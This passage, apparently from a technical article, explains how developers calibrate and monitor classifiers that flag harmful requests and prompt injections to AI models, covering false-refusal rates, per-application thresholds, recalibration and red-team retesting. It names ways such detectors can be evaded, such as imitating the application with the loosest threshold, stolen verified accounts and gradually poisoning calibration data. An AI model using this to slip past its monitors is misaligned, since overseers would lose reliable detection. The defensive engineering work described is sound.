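The final design had the lowest overhead, but two others refused less traffic. The paper also compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, since the newer paper's own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

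These rates include caught attacks, so precision can't be calculated from them alone. At a rate of 0.05%, a million requests would produce 500 refusals. If ten of the requests were attacks and the system caught 95% of them, only about 1.9% of refusals would be correct. Blocking would still be worthwhile on average if a missed attack did more than about 52 times as much harm as a needless refusal, which seems plausible when the attacker wants help with chemical weapons.

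The predictions of the probe and the language model were also less similar than those of two language-model classifiers. The developers measured this on jailbreak attempts, so the result doesn't show whether the stages share false alarms. The refusal rates also don't indicate what a first stage trained only on benign inputs would achieve, because both stages learned from harmful examples.

### Separate detectors for narrow applications

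A developer can often make benign-only detection easier by fitting a separate detector to each application. Suppose a company receives equal numbers of invoices and creative writing requests. Benign scores in both applications follow a Gaussian with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for invoices and 3 for creative writing. A shared threshold with an overall FPR of 1% would be about 6.2, which would flag almost no invoices and 2% of the creative requests. A separate threshold with a 1% FPR on invoices would be about 2.3, so it would catch an injection with a score of 4 that the shared threshold would miss.

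Separate detectors also let the developer choose a different response for each application. An alarm on an invoice could delay payment, while an alarm on a poem might only go into a log.

Using a separate detector for each application works when each application has stable inputs and enough benign examples. At a target FPR of 0.1%, ten applications would need at least 999 calibration inputs each. The system must also know which application an input belongs to. If a program infers this from the text, an attacker can imitate the application with the loosest detector. A general chat service gains less, because its users can change the subject at any time.

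The developer can also set different rules for different groups of users. Anthropic lets organisations apply for verified access to models with fewer restrictions on legitimate cybersecurity or life-science work. If verification lowers the base rate of attacks, the same score implies a lower probability of attack, so the cost rule supports a less disruptive response. This argument is weaker if an attacker has stolen a verified account.

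### Watching alarm rates and recalibrating

The developer should track the alarm rate for each application, language and type of image, as well as the total. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day and normally flags 100. If 20 of the requests are now about medical scans and the detector flags 12 of them, the total rises only to about 112, which is within normal daily variation. The alarm rate for scans, however, is 60%, compared with the usual 1%, which clearly shows that the detector fails on them.

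When the alarm rate rises, a person should label a sample of the alarms before anyone changes the threshold, because an automatic reset could hide an attack. On the campaign day in the earlier example, 24,200 of a million requests were attacks. A threshold reset to flag 1% of that day's traffic would raise only 10,000 alarms, so it could catch at most 41% of the attacks.

Recalibrating only on inputs that passed causes the opposite problem. Each update removes the highest-scoring benign inputs from the calibration data, so the next threshold is lower. If the target is 1% each time and the benign traffic doesn't change, the FPR after *k* thresholds is

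*1 − 0.99ᵏ*

After ten thresholds, it is 9.6%. Missed attacks also remain in the data, so the detector may learn to treat them as normal.

A safer method is to label random samples of both passed and flagged inputs, remove the attacks, and weight each remaining input by the number of inputs it represents. If the developer labels one in 1,000 passed inputs and one in ten flagged inputs, each benign passed input counts 1,000 times and each benign flagged input counts ten times. The weighted scores then represent benign traffic as a whole. Limiting how many inputs any account can contribute makes it harder for an attacker to shift the data gradually. Waiting a few weeks before using new data gives the developer time to find and remove attacks that reviewers missed.

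The developer can also add trusted examples of a harmless subject instead of live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* used a general pool of benign data collected from contractors. It also reports that, in early experiments, adding harmless categories that a previous version had refused too often could reduce false positives. For a benign-only detector, a hospital could supply ordinary questions about scans. The developer should then test the detector on scan questions from other sources, because the added examples in *PIDS-Bench* mostly helped with prompts of the same style.

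Every update also needs to be tested on attacks, since a detector that accepts a wider range of inputs as normal may accept some attacks too. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless questions, it checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful ones. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

Attacks the developer hasn't seen test a detector better than known ones. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses in Claude Code's action classifier, Anthropic changed the classifier and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Before replacing a detector, the developer can run both versions on live traffic and label the inputs that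 only the old one flags, since these include any attacks the new version no longer catches.
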